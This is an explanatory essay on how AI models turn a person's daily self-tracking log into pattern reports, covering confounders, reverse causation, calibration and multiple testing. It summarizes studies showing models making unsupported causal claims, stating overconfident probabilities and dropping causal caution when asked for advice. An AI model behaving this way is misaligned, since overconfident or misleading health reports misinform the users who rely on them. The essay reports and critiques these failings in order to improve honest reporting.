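A person checking the link between time outdoors and mood could begin by sending the same file and request to the model ten times, in new chats with memory off. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) recommends many runs, after finding that two AI agents could reach different conclusions from the same data. For each run, the person notes whether the report mentions the link, what figure it gives and whether it describes an association or a cause. If seven of the ten reports mention the link, that shows how consistently the model reports it, not that the link has a 70% chance of being real.

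The runs may also fall into distinct groups. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), agents' conclusions about the red-card data clustered around a moderate yes and a weak no. An average would have described neither group, so it is better to report both answers and find the choice that separates them.

The next step is to vary the analysis deliberately. Gao and Xiao designed a system for published research in which one agent lists possible choices and another rejects the invalid ones before any results exist. A person can do something similar by asking for a list of reasonable analyses in a chat that doesn't contain the log, then running every one. Choosing the list after seeing the results would be another search. Suppose the alternatives give these results, with *p*-values that allow for the autocorrelation in each version:

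| Analysis | Correlation | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Original daily values | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Ranks instead of values | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Weekday–weekend differences removed | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Straight-line trends removed | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Changes from the day before | 0.12 | 0.40 |

Gao and Xiao summarize such results by the share of valid analyses that keep the original direction and the share that are also significant. Here the shares are 100% and 0%. For one of the ten published papers they examined, 95% of the alternative analyses kept the direction but only 3% were also significant. These shares are not probabilities, because near-identical analyses each count separately and several can repeat the same mistake.

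The last row should be treated separately because differencing can hide a real link between slower changes. A fair report might therefore read: "You tended to feel better on days when you spent longer outdoors. The correlation was between 0.24 and 0.35, depending on the method, and weaker for day-to-day changes. None of these results was statistically significant, and I found the link by searching 66 pairs."

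If the person chooses one of these analyses in advance and runs it on the next 60 days as held-out data, they should report the new result beside the old one. Averaging the two would carry over the exaggeration from the original search. A new correlation of 0.15, again with about 28 effective days, would be consistent with a real link that has not changed since the first period but is weaker than first estimated. It would also be consistent with no link, and the person would need more days of data to tell the two apart.

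## Telling an association from a cause

Suppose the log is accurate, the *p*-value accounts for both autocorrelation and the search, and the correlation between time outdoors and mood appears again in the next 60 days. The person can say that they tend to feel better on days when they spend longer outdoors. They still don't know whether an extra walk would help, because something else may have produced the correlation both times.

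People often don't ask whether an association is causal. Psychologists call belief in a causal link without supporting evidence an *illusion of causality*. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025), people can form such beliefs even when they know that one thing has no plausible way of causing the other.

### Other explanations for the same correlation

A *confounder* is something that influences both variables and so makes them move together. Weekends are an obvious candidate. Someone with an office job has more time to go outside on a Saturday, and may also feel better because they are not at work. The table describes a log in which time outdoors is unrelated to mood among weekdays and among weekends, but the two have a correlation of 0.35 across all days.

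| Days | Number | Average minutes outdoors | Average mood | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 42 | 48 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Weekend days | 18 | 88 | 7.1 | 0 |
| All days | 60 | 60 | 6.0 | 0.35 |

Within both weekdays and weekends, the standard deviations are 25 minutes for time outdoors and one point for mood. The whole correlation arises because, at weekends, time outdoors is 40 minutes longer and mood is 1.6 points higher. Another 60 days would show the same correlation, so testing on held-out days would not expose the mistake of treating it as causal.

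Separating the groups leaves few days in each. With 18 weekend days, a correlation must exceed about 0.47 to be significant, even if the days are independent. It is usually better to subtract each group's average from its own days and then correlate what remains across the whole log. In the example log, this lowered the correlation only from 0.35 to 0.29, so weekends explain little of the link.

The season can do the same, as in the spring example, where light evenings and the end of a dispute raised both columns. Removing the trends from the example log left a correlation of 0.24. Weather also varies from day to day, and sunshine may both draw the person outside and lift their mood, even if they only see it through a window. The log has no weather column, but a model could add one from public records if it knew the dates and the place. A friend's visit may also get the person out of the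 house and cheer them up, but no public record will show it.

*From health trackers to compasses* (Goodday, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "micro-confounders" for the many momentary influences that distort wearable signals and their links with health. Heart-rate variability, for example, responds to food, alcohol, noise, hormones, temperature and stress. When a pattern report links it to one habit, that habit is only one of many possible explanations, most of which are not recorded in the log.

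*Reverse causation* means that the supposed effect is really the cause. Someone who wakes up cheerful may be more likely to go for a walk, and someone who feels low may stay on the sofa. Time outdoors would then be a result of good mood, and making the person go outside would not improve their mood.

*Regression to the mean* is the tendency of an extreme value to be followed by a more ordinary one. A very bad day usually combines a lasting cause, such as poor health, with some bad luck, such as a missed train, and the bad luck seldom repeats. Suppose mood averages 6 with a standard deviation of 1.2, and one evening the person rates it 3.6. If mood has an autocorrelation of 0.6, the best guess for the next evening is about 4.6. If the days are independent, it is 6. In both cases, the person can expect to feel better even if they do nothing to improve their mood.

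If someone tends to take a long walk the day after a bad evening, their mood will usually improve even if the walk has no effect, and a report might read "your mood recovers when you get outside". A fairer test would compare those days with days when they stayed in after an equally bad evening. The same problem affects any remedy people try when things are at their worst, including asking a chatbot for advice.

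Regression to the mean would not explain the correlation of 0.35, though. On the day of the walk, the person's mood is better than the day before but still well below average. Walks taken in response to bad days would therefore make time outdoors look worse for mood than it is. Someone whose walks help could have a log that shows no correlation.

### Why a model should not adjust for everything

A model can adjust for confounders by adding columns to its regression, but adding every available column can make the answer worse. Suppose going outside improves mood because the person walks. Comparing only days with the same number of steps would hide the benefit, because the comparison holds constant the walking that produces it.

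Adjusting for a column that both variables influence can create a false link. Suppose the person uses screens less after time outdoors and more when they feel low. If they spent hours outside and still used their phone all evening, low mood is a likely reason. Among days with equal screen use, more time outdoors therefore tends to go with lower mood, even if the two are unrelated. The missing diary entries described earlier cause a similar error, because both mood and time outdoors affected whether the person filled in the diary.

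Deciding which role each of the 12 columns plays takes knowledge of how the person lives, because no calculation on the columns can settle it. The model has to request that knowledge or state its assumptions.

### What time order settles

The person rates their mood in the evening, after most of their time outdoors. Tonight's mood cannot have caused this afternoon's walk, so the order of events rules out the simplest form of reverse causation. But an earlier good mood may have caused the walk and lasted into the evening.

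Suppose a good evening makes the person more likely to go out the next day, so that time outdoors has a correlation of 0.58 with the *previous* evening's mood. If mood has a correlation of 0.6 from one evening to the next, time outdoors will also have a correlation of about 0.35 (0.58 × 0.6) with mood later the same day, even if going out has no effect on mood.

The analyst can look for this by correlating time outdoors with the previous evening's mood, which the walk cannot have affected. If that correlation is at least as strong as the one with the same evening's mood, it suggests that mood influences walking rather than the reverse. The autoregressive model described earlier includes the previous evening's mood as a predictor, and in this example it would correctly show no effect of time outdoors. It works less well if whether the person goes out depends on their mood that morning, because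 the log contains no morning rating and the previous evening's is only a rough substitute.

Time order also doesn't rule out a common cause that acts on one variable before the other, such as a cold that raises resting heart rate the night before a bad day. The arrows in person-specific networks have the same weakness, because they only show which variables predict which others. Even the order may be uncertain, because a daily total of minutes outdoors can include a walk the person took after rating their mood.

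### A month without alcohol

*Individual-centric N-of-1 trials* (Piccininni, Wiehn and Konigorski, 2026) shows what a careful causal analysis of one person's diary involves. A healthy man in his early thirties in Berlin had decided to join a campaign to give up alcohol for January 2024, and wanted to know how this would affect his mood. Every eight hours from early December to early March, he recorded his mood on a scale from −2 to 2, his drinks and whether he had met anyone socially. The spreadsheet hid earlier days' entries so that they would not influence new ones. He made all 264 scheduled entries, 93 of them during the month without alcohol.

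His average mood was 0.54 in the month he gave up alcohol and 0.47 during the rest of the study. It would be careless to report this as "giving up alcohol improved your mood", because the two periods differed in other ways. Days off made up 43% of entries when he was free to drink and 31% when he was abstaining, and social contact fell from 28% to 15%. Both were associated with better mood, so having less of them could have hidden some benefit of abstaining.

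Piccininni and colleagues first asked how this man's expected mood at each point in the study would have differed between always abstaining and always drinking as usual. This question is more precise than "Does alcohol affect my mood?" because it specifies the two courses of action, the outcome, the person and the period.

They then drew a diagram with an arrow from each assumed cause to its effect. It showed days off and social contact influencing both drinking and mood. Earlier mood could also affect later drinking, and earlier drinking could affect later mood and social contact.

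Three regressions estimated how social contact, drinking and mood depended on their assumed causes. Simulations based on these regressions repeated the study 800 times with the man always abstaining and 800 times with him drinking as usual. The average difference in mood was 0.05 points on a five-point scale, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.15. This is a small effect, and the data are consistent with no effect.

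The timing of the drinks was more suggestive. Drinks in the same eight-hour period had no clear relation to mood, but each drink in the previous period was associated with about 15% lower odds of a higher mood rating. The estimated benefit of abstaining was 0.13 in the morning (−0.04 to 0.29) and about zero at midnight. A hangover effect is plausible, although the morning interval also includes zero.

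The estimate of 0.05 comes from how mood followed drinking throughout the study, not just from correcting the raw difference of 0.07 for days off. The analysis assumed that abstaining affects mood only through the number of drinks. Pride in finishing the month, or boredom at parties, would break that assumption. The analysis also assumed that only events in the current and previous eight hours directly affected mood, and that the relations between the variables stayed the same for three months. It made no allowance for the man's three days of illness in January, which may have affected his mood. The interval would be wider if it allowed for doubts about these assumptions.

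This approach lets a reader see the assumptions and disagree with them. A comparable question for the 60-day log would be "How much better would my evening mood have been, on average over these 60 days, if I had spent an hour outdoors every day instead of staying in?" The diagram would need arrows from days off, weather, company and earlier mood. The man in Berlin had a column for social contact because he and a researcher had planned what to record. The example log has no such column, so a model that reports an "effect" of time outdoors has to assume that company doesn't matter.

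### How models explain a bad day

People also ask models to explain single days, which is harder still because each day happens only once. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined how models do this, using phone and wearable data from three groups of American college students. StudentLife followed 48 students for a ten-week term, while GLOBEM (497 students) and CollegeExperience (215 students) covered several years.

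They picked 829 "anomalous" days on which a student's activity, sleep or mood was unusually low compared with that student's recent record. They then had three small models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5-nano, explain each day from a three-day record ending on it. They gave each model three levels of evidence. The lowest level included only activity, sleep and mood. The middle level added signals such as phone use and conversation, and the highest also included context such as location or the academic calendar.

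The study also compared an *open prompt* with a *bounded prompt*. Both asked what "may have contributed" to the day. The bounded prompt strictly required the model to use only the listed evidence, acknowledge gaps, separate observations from interpretations and express uncertainty when the evidence was weak. The open prompt included milder reminders of the same kind, so it already asked for more care than most people's questions do. Three models explained each day at three levels of evidence with both prompts, which produced 18 explanations per day and 14,922 in all.

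Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged each explanation for epistemic overreach using 16 yes-or-no questions in five groups. The table shows how often it answered yes under the open prompt, with the range across the three datasets.

| Type of overreach | Questions | Example | Answered "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 3 | Treating two things that occurred together as cause and effect | 30–39% |
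| Confidence | 3 | Presenting speculation as established | 23–26% |
| Diagnosis | 3 | Inferring burnout or distress from behavior | 17–22% |
| Missing context | 3 | Treating a missing record as a normal day | 2–4% |
| Timing | 4 | Blaming a later event for an earlier day | almost never |

Unsupported causal claims were the most common problem in every dataset. The models usually described the day correctly and kept events in order, but then attributed the day to a cause the record did not establish, such as stress, fatigue or social withdrawal. Checking the figures and dates would not have caught many of these errors.

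An explanation's overall score is the share of the 16 questions answered yes, so lower is better. Each cell below shows the average score under the open prompt, then under the bounded prompt.

| Model | StudentLife | GLOBEM | CollegeExperience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.121 → 0.066 | 0.054 → 0.042 | 0.090 → 0.060 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.170 → 0.148 | 0.155 → 0.127 | 0.137 → 0.128 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.214 → 0.080 | 0.207 → 0.080 | 0.200 → 0.082 |
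| All three | 0.168 → 0.098 | 0.139 → 0.083 | 0.142 → 0.090 |

For GPT-5-nano on StudentLife, the fall from 0.214 to 0.080 is a drop from about 3.4 kinds of overreach per explanation under the open prompt to 1.3 under the bounded one. Qwen improved much less. In five of the 27 combinations of model, dataset and level of evidence, the bounded prompt raised the score. Three of these were for Llama, whose scores were already very low. The largest relative rise was from 0.016 to 0.026. The other two were for Qwen and could be due to chance.

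Giving the models more evidence did not reliably raise their scores. On StudentLife, the average open-prompt score was 0.170 with the least evidence and 0.168 with the most. It fell from 0.164 to 0.125 on GLOBEM and from 0.165 to 0.102 on CollegeExperience, but those falls came from Llama and Qwen. GPT-5-nano's score rose slightly on all three datasets. Zhu and colleagues suggest that extra context can give a model more material for an explanation without showing that the explanation is true. For example, a deadline in the calendar makes "academic pressure" sound convincing, whether or not the student was worried about it.

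### How much the audit can show

Zhu and colleagues called a day anomalous if it fell at least one standard deviation below the student's recent average. In bell-shaped data, ordinary variation produces such a day about one time in six, so a 60-day log would contain about ten of them in each column even if nothing special had happened. For many of the 829 days, the best explanation may have been that the student had a slightly low day, which needs no particular cause. None of the 16 questions covers whether the model considered this.

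The models also don't check whether a recorded value is possible. One GLOBEM case contained a record of 25.67 hours of sleep, labeled as a poor night. GPT-5-nano suggested possible explanations when it should have questioned the data.

The bounded prompt also has a weak rule about causal claims. It forbids the model to assert that one thing caused another "unless both X and Y are observed in the data", a condition that any two columns in the same log meet. Under this rule alone, a model could attribute a good mood to time outdoors because it had records of both. A better rule would require the model to name other explanations for the link and state which the data can rule out.

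What counts as overreach is also debatable. Zhu and colleagues argue that even a hedged claim such as "may suggest stress" goes too far if nothing in the record points to stress. In one case, Llama wrote under the bounded prompt that it could not determine why a student had been so inactive, but it offered interpretations anyway, and the judge marked five kinds of overreach. That standard makes sense for a finding that an app displays without being asked, but it seems too strict for a conversation. Both prompts included a request for possible causes, and a student asked "were you ill, or was it a day off?" can often answer. A low overreach score also doesn't prove that an explanation is good, because a reply that only repeated the measurements would score zero.

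Two of the researchers independently checked 100 explanations and agreed in 75% of cases on whether the explanation contained any overreach. Their scores for the same explanation differed by 0.091 on average, more than the overall benefit of the bounded prompt on any dataset. Zhu and colleagues don't report how well the two researchers agreed with the judge. Averaging thousands of scores removes most random disagreement, but it would not remove a consistent bias in the judge. The file given to the judge stated which prompt had produced each explanation, which may have biased its scores in favor of the bounded ones.

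These problems make the exact scores uncertain. The finding that unsupported causal claims far outnumber timing errors is more secure, because the gap is large and appeared in all three datasets. The results are weak evidence about current leading models, because all three models tested were small. Zhu and colleagues did not intend the study as a ranking.

### Stronger models

Larger models can distinguish correlation from cause, but they don't always mention the difference when giving advice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested four models on six business scenarios in which a correlation had other plausible explanations. In one, companies that adopted AI had 15% lower labor costs, but they also differed in size and industry. One version of each request asked the model to examine the data academically from a causal perspective, and the other asked for advice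 to present at a management meeting. An answer counted as cautious if it named at least one specific problem, such as a confounder or reverse causation.

Okumura then replied to requests for advice with one sentence: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." The table shows what share of the 60 answers in each cell were cautious.

| Model | Academic request | Request for advice | After the follow-up |
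|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 73% |

The wording of the requests partly explains the contrast, since the academic request and the follow-up both told the model to think about causes. The answers to them show that the models can name rival explanations when reminded, but not that they would do so unprompted. The form of the request for advice also mattered. When the user asked how to judge whether another company's results were a good reason to adopt AI, 34 of 40 answers were cautious. In the other five scenarios, where the user already had a course of action in mind, 1 of 200 answers was cautious.

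Claude Opus 4.7 did the scoring, and Okumura checked only 50 answers, all from that same model. The scenarios were also unrelated to health. Even so, people with a daily log are more likely to ask for advice, such as "what should I change to improve my mood?", than for a review of the causal evidence.

Some newer models do very well when a question names the cause and effect to examine. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) let models collect data from simulated systems and answer questions about those systems. On a set of simple questions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 100% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 98%, but GPT-6 Astra scored 62% with the same setup.

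A harder test was closer to an open request for patterns. Each model had to find out why the output of a simulated system, such as a greenhouse, had dropped, and then recommend a fix. It could choose among about 25 controls and run 15 experiments. The systems were designed to mislead anyone who relied on correlations.

| Trap | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| A confounder makes a harmless reading look like the cause | 53% | 61% | 61% |
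| The existing records are a biased selection | 58% | 56% | 50% |
| The correlation points in the wrong direction | 38% | 56% | 39% |
| Two separate causes each explain part of the drop | 2% | 6% | 0% |

The figures show how often the recommended fix worked. Those for the two GPT models come from only six systems of each kind, tested three times, so small differences between models mean little. Across all kinds of system, GPT-6 Astra found a working fix 53% of the time, but it found one and also explained the cause correctly only 43% of the time.

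A simple program that ranked the controls by their correlation with output and then tested them found a working fix 51% of the time, almost as often as Astra. This suggests that correlations are useful for deciding what to try first. But the program and the models could run experiments on batches of 400 units, while the person with the log has no experiments, only 60 days of data that depend on one another.

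When experiments are impossible, an analyst may have to say that the data cannot answer the question. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested whether 12 models recognize such cases by giving them invented stories with matching tables of data. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, but soil that nobody measured affects both their decision and the amount of erosion. For some questions, the correct response was to decline to estimate an effect.

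Every model could work out from the stories what influenced what. The most common error in reasoning was claiming that the data could reveal an effect when they could not. Models that correctly answered nearly all the answerable questions still declined only about half of the unanswerable ones. GPT-6 Astra was best at judging which questions the data could answer. On the more realistic of two exams, it was correct on 96% of the tasks with a definite right answer, including those where the right answer was to decline. Claude Fable 5.1 was correct on 69%, partly because safety filters blocked some of its answers.

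The mistaken claims usually relied on an *instrument*, an outside influence, such as the subsidy, that changes the suspected cause. In a daily log, rain may be a poor instrument for measuring how going out affects mood. It keeps the person indoors on days they did not choose, but it may also lower mood directly, in which case comparing wet and dry days overstates the benefit of going out.

These tests were easier than interpreting a diary in one important way, because Leban and colleagues' stories specified which causes existed, including the unmeasured ones. A daily log doesn't include that information, so a model that reasons well from a causal diagram it is given may still draw the wrong one from someone's log.

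The person can supply some of the missing information. Before asking for advice, they could ask the model what else might explain the link between time outdoors and mood, and which of those things the log does not record. A good answer would include the weather, who they were with and their mood that morning. They may remember that they spent most of their long afternoons outside with the same friend, which would be a good reason to doubt that the fresh air improved their mood. If no such explanation stands out, the link is worth testing. *Personalization of Large Foundation Models for Health Interventions* (Konigorski, Vedder and colleagues, 2026) proposes using models to suggest what might help and an experiment on the individual to show whether it does.

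## Stating how sure the report should be

Before anyone tests the link between time outdoors and mood, the pattern report has to give the person an estimate of how likely the link is to be real. That estimate helps only if it is well *calibrated*, meaning that the model's stated confidence matches how often its claims turn out to be true. If a model gives each of 100 patterns a 70% chance of being real, about 70 of them should hold up in new data.

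A useful report is well calibrated and also gives real patterns a higher chance than false ones. Suppose a third of the patterns a model reports are real, and it gives every pattern a 33% chance of being real. Its confidence would be well calibrated, but it would not help the reader choose between the patterns.

### Why hedging words do not supply calibration

"Your mood may be linked to time outdoors" could mean a 5% chance or a 95% chance, so no later result could show that the sentence was wrong. A hedge can also hide a complete lack of evidence, because it weakens a claim without supporting it. Zhu and colleagues, for example, treated "may suggest stress" as overreach if nothing in the data was relevant to stress.

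Hedges could still carry information if a model used each one consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by asking the same question several more times and counting how many of the new answers did not contradict it. They averaged these estimates for each hedge, such as "I think" or "it is likely".

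A model's average confidence when it used a given hedge on one set of questions predicted its confidence fairly well on similar questions, but less well on other kinds. For GPT-5, the typical error rose from 0.11 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose only from 0.08 to 0.12. Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order from task to task, but much of that consistency came from counting "no hedge" as a hedge. Without it, the rank correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39. A reader who has learned what a model means by "probably" in answers about history can't assume the word means the same in a report on their sleep.

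### Asking the model for a percentage

Percentages are easier to check. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 15 models answered 200 multiple-choice questions three times each and stated how likely each answer was to be right. The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

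Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and always states 25%. This does not necessarily mean they were poorly calibrated, because the score also penalizes uncertainty. A model that was right 60% of the time and always stated 60% would be perfectly calibrated but would score 0.24. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score of 0.367, however, does show serious overconfidence. Nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or above 80%, and many of the answers it gave with high probabilities were wrong.

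Some questions had answers that no model could know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The better models usually stated about 25% confidence in their answers to these, so they could tell when they were guessing. This is harder with a daily log because the correlation of 0.35 looks like an answer.

Small models, the kind that can run on a phone or laptop, are less promising. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state close to the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that part of the problem is how models report their confidence. It found well-calibrated information about accuracy in the models' internal activity, but the percentages they stated hardly reflected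 it. Researchers can use that information to correct the percentages, but someone using a health app cannot.

These tests measure confidence in answers that are already right or wrong. A model with a perfect score could correctly report with 99% confidence that the correlation in the log is 0.35 and still be unable to estimate how likely the link is to last. That probability depends on the length of the log and the plausibility of the link, and it can be calculated.

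### How often a reported pattern is real

Imagine 1,000 candidate links from logs like the example, of which 10% are real. Suppose each real link is a correlation of 0.15, measured over 60 independent days. A test at the usual 5% threshold has 21% *power*, meaning that it detects 21% of the real links. It therefore flags 21 of the 100 real links and 45 of the 900 false ones. Of the 66 links reported, 21 are real, or about one in three. In general,

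$$P(\text{real}\mid\text{reported}) = \frac{\pi\,w}{\pi\,w+(1-\pi)\,\alpha},$$

where π is the share of candidates that are real, *w* is the power and α is the false positive rate. The table shows how the answer moves when the inputs change.

| Situation | Share real | Power | False positive rate | Reported links that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 21% | 5% | 32% |
| Mostly far-fetched candidates | 1% | 21% | 5% | 4% |
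| Candidates as likely as not | 50% | 21% | 5% | 81% |
| Real correlations of 0.35 | 10% | 79% | 5% | 64% |
| 28 effective days, corrected test | 10% | 12% | 5% | 21% |
| 28 effective days, uncorrected test | 10% | 30% | 18% | 16% |
| Bonferroni threshold for 66 pairs | 10% | 1.3% | 0.076% | 66% |

How sure the report should be depends heavily on the share of candidate links that are real, which can't be calculated precisely from the log. Ignoring autocorrelation raises the power, but it raises the false positive rate by more. The Bonferroni threshold makes a reported link twice as likely to be real as at the starting point, but it misses nearly all the real links.

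These figures describe every link that passes a test, from the barely significant to the overwhelming. For a single result, it is better to compare how likely that result would be with and without a real link:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before}\times\frac{\text{likelihood of the result if the link is real}}{\text{likelihood of the result if it is not}}.$$

With 28 effective days, a correlation of 0.35 is about three times as likely if the true correlation is 0.15 as if it is zero. A 10% starting chance is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by three gives 3 to 9, or a 25% chance that the link between time outdoors and mood is real. An analyst who treated the 60 days as independent would multiply by 12 and get 57%.

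The number of pairs searched should influence the starting chance, although it does not appear in this formula. With 66 pairs, a starting chance of 10% means expecting six or seven real links. Someone who expects only two or three should start at about 4%, which gives an answer of 11%. If the person already had good reason to suspect this particular link, 30% might be a fair start, which would give 56%. A model that gives a single percentage should therefore state the starting chance it assumed.

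For simplicity, the calculation treats a link as either absent or exactly 0.15. It also counts a link as "real" if the correlation would persist, even if a confounder such as weekends produces it entirely.

More data can even hide this problem. A watch that records heart rate every minute collects 86,400 readings in 60 days, and an analysis that treats them as independent will produce a very narrow confidence interval. Yoo and Ioannidis (2026), in *Addressing threats to validity in large dataset research*, call a similar problem in medical databases "precision without validity". Extra readings reduce random error but not confounding, which an ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for.

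### What is true of people and what is true of one person

The starting chance can come from general knowledge, but findings about groups can be a poor guide to individuals. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, give the example of typing. Fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have practiced more, yet any one typist makes more mistakes when typing faster.

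A process is *ergodic* if following one person over time gives the same averages, spreads and correlations as measuring many people at one moment. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025) explain in *Ergodicity in psychology* that the process must be stationary and everyone must share the same statistical properties. Peter Molenaar, who brought the idea into psychology, argued that psychological processes hardly ever meet these conditions. Molenaar and Campbell conclude in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology* that researchers usually have to study variation within a person to learn about that person.

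Hamaker and Schuurman illustrate the danger with an invented diary study. Each person feels less anxious after a drink, but the people who drink more are more anxious on average. A model given only the comparison between people could report that drinking goes with more anxiety, when the user's own diary shows the reverse. Neither result would establish whether drinking eases or worsens the person's anxiety in the long run.

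Fisher and colleagues measured how far groups and individuals differ in six studies. In one, 78 people, some with depression or anxiety disorders, rated their feelings four times a day for about a month. Across people at a single moment, fear and avoidance of activities had an average correlation of 0.46. Within one person over time, the average was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.23 between people. With about 130 answers each, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.08, or somewhat more with autocorrelation, so most of the variation reflects real differences. A few people had a negative correlation, and *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* points out that they seemed more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid.

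Group averages were less misleading for positive and negative mood, where the average correlation within people was often close to the correlation between people. But in all nine comparisons across the six studies, individuals' correlations varied at least twice as much as the group correlations.

General knowledge should therefore serve as a starting estimate with its own margin of error. Suppose studies that followed people day by day found an average correlation of 0.15 between time outdoors and mood, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between people (both figures are invented). With 28 effective days, the log's correlation of 0.35 has a standard error of about 0.2. The two sources then get equal weight, so the best guess for this person is their midpoint, 0.25, with a range from about −0.03 to 0.53. With 200 effective days, the log would get most of the weight, and the best guess would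 be 0.33.

The report should give the result from the person's log and the general research finding separately before combining them. Otherwise a model can repeat common advice about fresh air as if it had found the pattern in the person's data. The report should also give more weight to studies that followed the same people over time than to studies that compared different people. A finding that people who live near parks are happier would not show how one person's mood varies from day to day.

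### Ten insights from one week

PhysioLLM, an early health assistant from the MIT Media Lab, shows what can go wrong when a model has to explain every correlation from general knowledge. In *PhysioLLM*, Fang, Danry and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4-turbo a summary of one week of a person's Fitbit data, with correlations between the measurements. They told it to produce at least ten insights, each with an explanation and a score from 0 to 10 for how likely it was to be the most important factor in the person's sleep.

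With seven days of data, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 to be significant, even if you test only one pair and the days are independent. A week can't support ten separate findings about sleep. The 0-to-10 scores rank the insights but have no stated link to how often such insights are right.

Two sleep experts reviewed the system's output for one experimenter's data. They found it mostly reasonable but complained that it overinterpreted the correlations, given the small sample and the overlapping measurements. For example, more sedentary time went with a higher share of deep sleep, and the model's explanation was that this "could be due to the body's increased need to recover from activity". The experts dismissed the correlation because the person had not been active enough to need that kind of recovery. One wanted "more modest comments" because the model's statistics might be spurious.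 The other thought the explanations might not matter much, since users mainly want practical advice.

In a separate trial, 24 people each used one of three chatbots. Their confidence that they understood their sleep data rose by 1.28 points on a seven-point scale if the chatbot had a summary of their data, and by 1.05 points if it also had the correlations and insights. With eight people in each group, that difference could easily be chance, but the results give no evidence that the correlations and insights raised confidence further.

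The measure is also a problem. Fang and colleagues counted it as an improvement when participants who had been unsure later said firmly that exercise leads to better sleep. That may well be true of people in general, but a week of data could not justify greater certainty about any one participant. If a company judges its assistant by how sure users feel afterwards, it will reward overconfident reports.

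### How readers respond

Readers notice how confident a model sounds. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. With the models' usual explanations, people would rate a right answer above a wrong one only about 59% or 60% of the time, when chance is 50%. The models' internal probabilities would be higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time.

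Adding "I am not sure" or "I am somewhat sure" lowered people's confidence by sensible amounts. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations also raised people's confidence, but without improving their judgment. All three models are now old, and the questions came from exams and trivia quizzes, but there is little reason to think that people now respond differently to length.

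A later experiment, in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), suggests that an AI system's apparent certainty can affect people's confidence in their own decisions more than the correctness of its advice does. On a seven-point scale, their confidence averaged about 5.9 when the system's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. The difference in confidence between correct and incorrect advice was about half as large.

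People may not judge claims about themselves any better than trivia, even though they know their own lives. In *Dice in the Black Box* (Springer, Hollis and Whittaker, 2017), 12 people wrote about recent emotional events while an "intelligent" meter supposedly rated how positive their writing was. The meter moved at random, but the median rating of its accuracy was 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate". Several people tested it by typing cheerful or gloomy words and still believed it afterwards. One person excused its errors by saying "I did not give it enough to work with".

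That pilot was tiny, but larger studies point the same way. In *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018), 64 people saw readings of their skin's electrical activity, which rises with arousal. The readings were labeled "stressed" for some people, "alert and engaged" for others, and left unlabeled for the rest. The labels changed how people judged their own emotions, and some participants trusted the system over their own feelings. *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) found that people generally believed made-up predictions about their behavior, whether the predictions supposedly came from an AI system, astrology or a personality test.

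People accept vague descriptions as uniquely true of themselves, which psychologists call the *Barnum effect*. A user's reply of "that's so me" is therefore almost no evidence for a pattern. To use what the person knows, a model should ask about facts, such as who they were with on their long afternoons outside, before telling them what it found.

### Rewriting the careless sentence

The careless report on the example log read "Going outside lifts your mood." An honest version could read:

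> Over 60 days, you tended to feel better in the evening when you had spent longer outdoors. The correlation was 0.35, which is modest. Because your mood and your time outdoors often stay similar from one day to the next, the 60 days give about as much information as 28 independent ones, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.64. I picked this pair from the 66 pairs of columns I compared, so the link may be a coincidence, and if it is real, it is probably weaker than 0.35. If about one in ten such pairs are really linked, there is about a one in four chance that this one is. I can't tell from your log whether going outside improves your mood, because you may go out more when the sun is shining, when a friend is free or when you already feel good, and the log doesn't record any of these. To find out, you could toss a coin each morning for a few weeks to decide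 whether to take a walk, and compare your evenings.

One objection is that nobody will read this, since it is nearly 200 words long and ten patterns in the same style would fill several pages. The length is also a problem because some readers may trust a report more just because it is long, as the findings of Steyvers and colleagues suggest.

Part of the answer is to report fewer patterns and to state shared limits, such as the number of effective days, once for the whole report. The rest is to begin with a short version and put the details below it for anyone who wants them:

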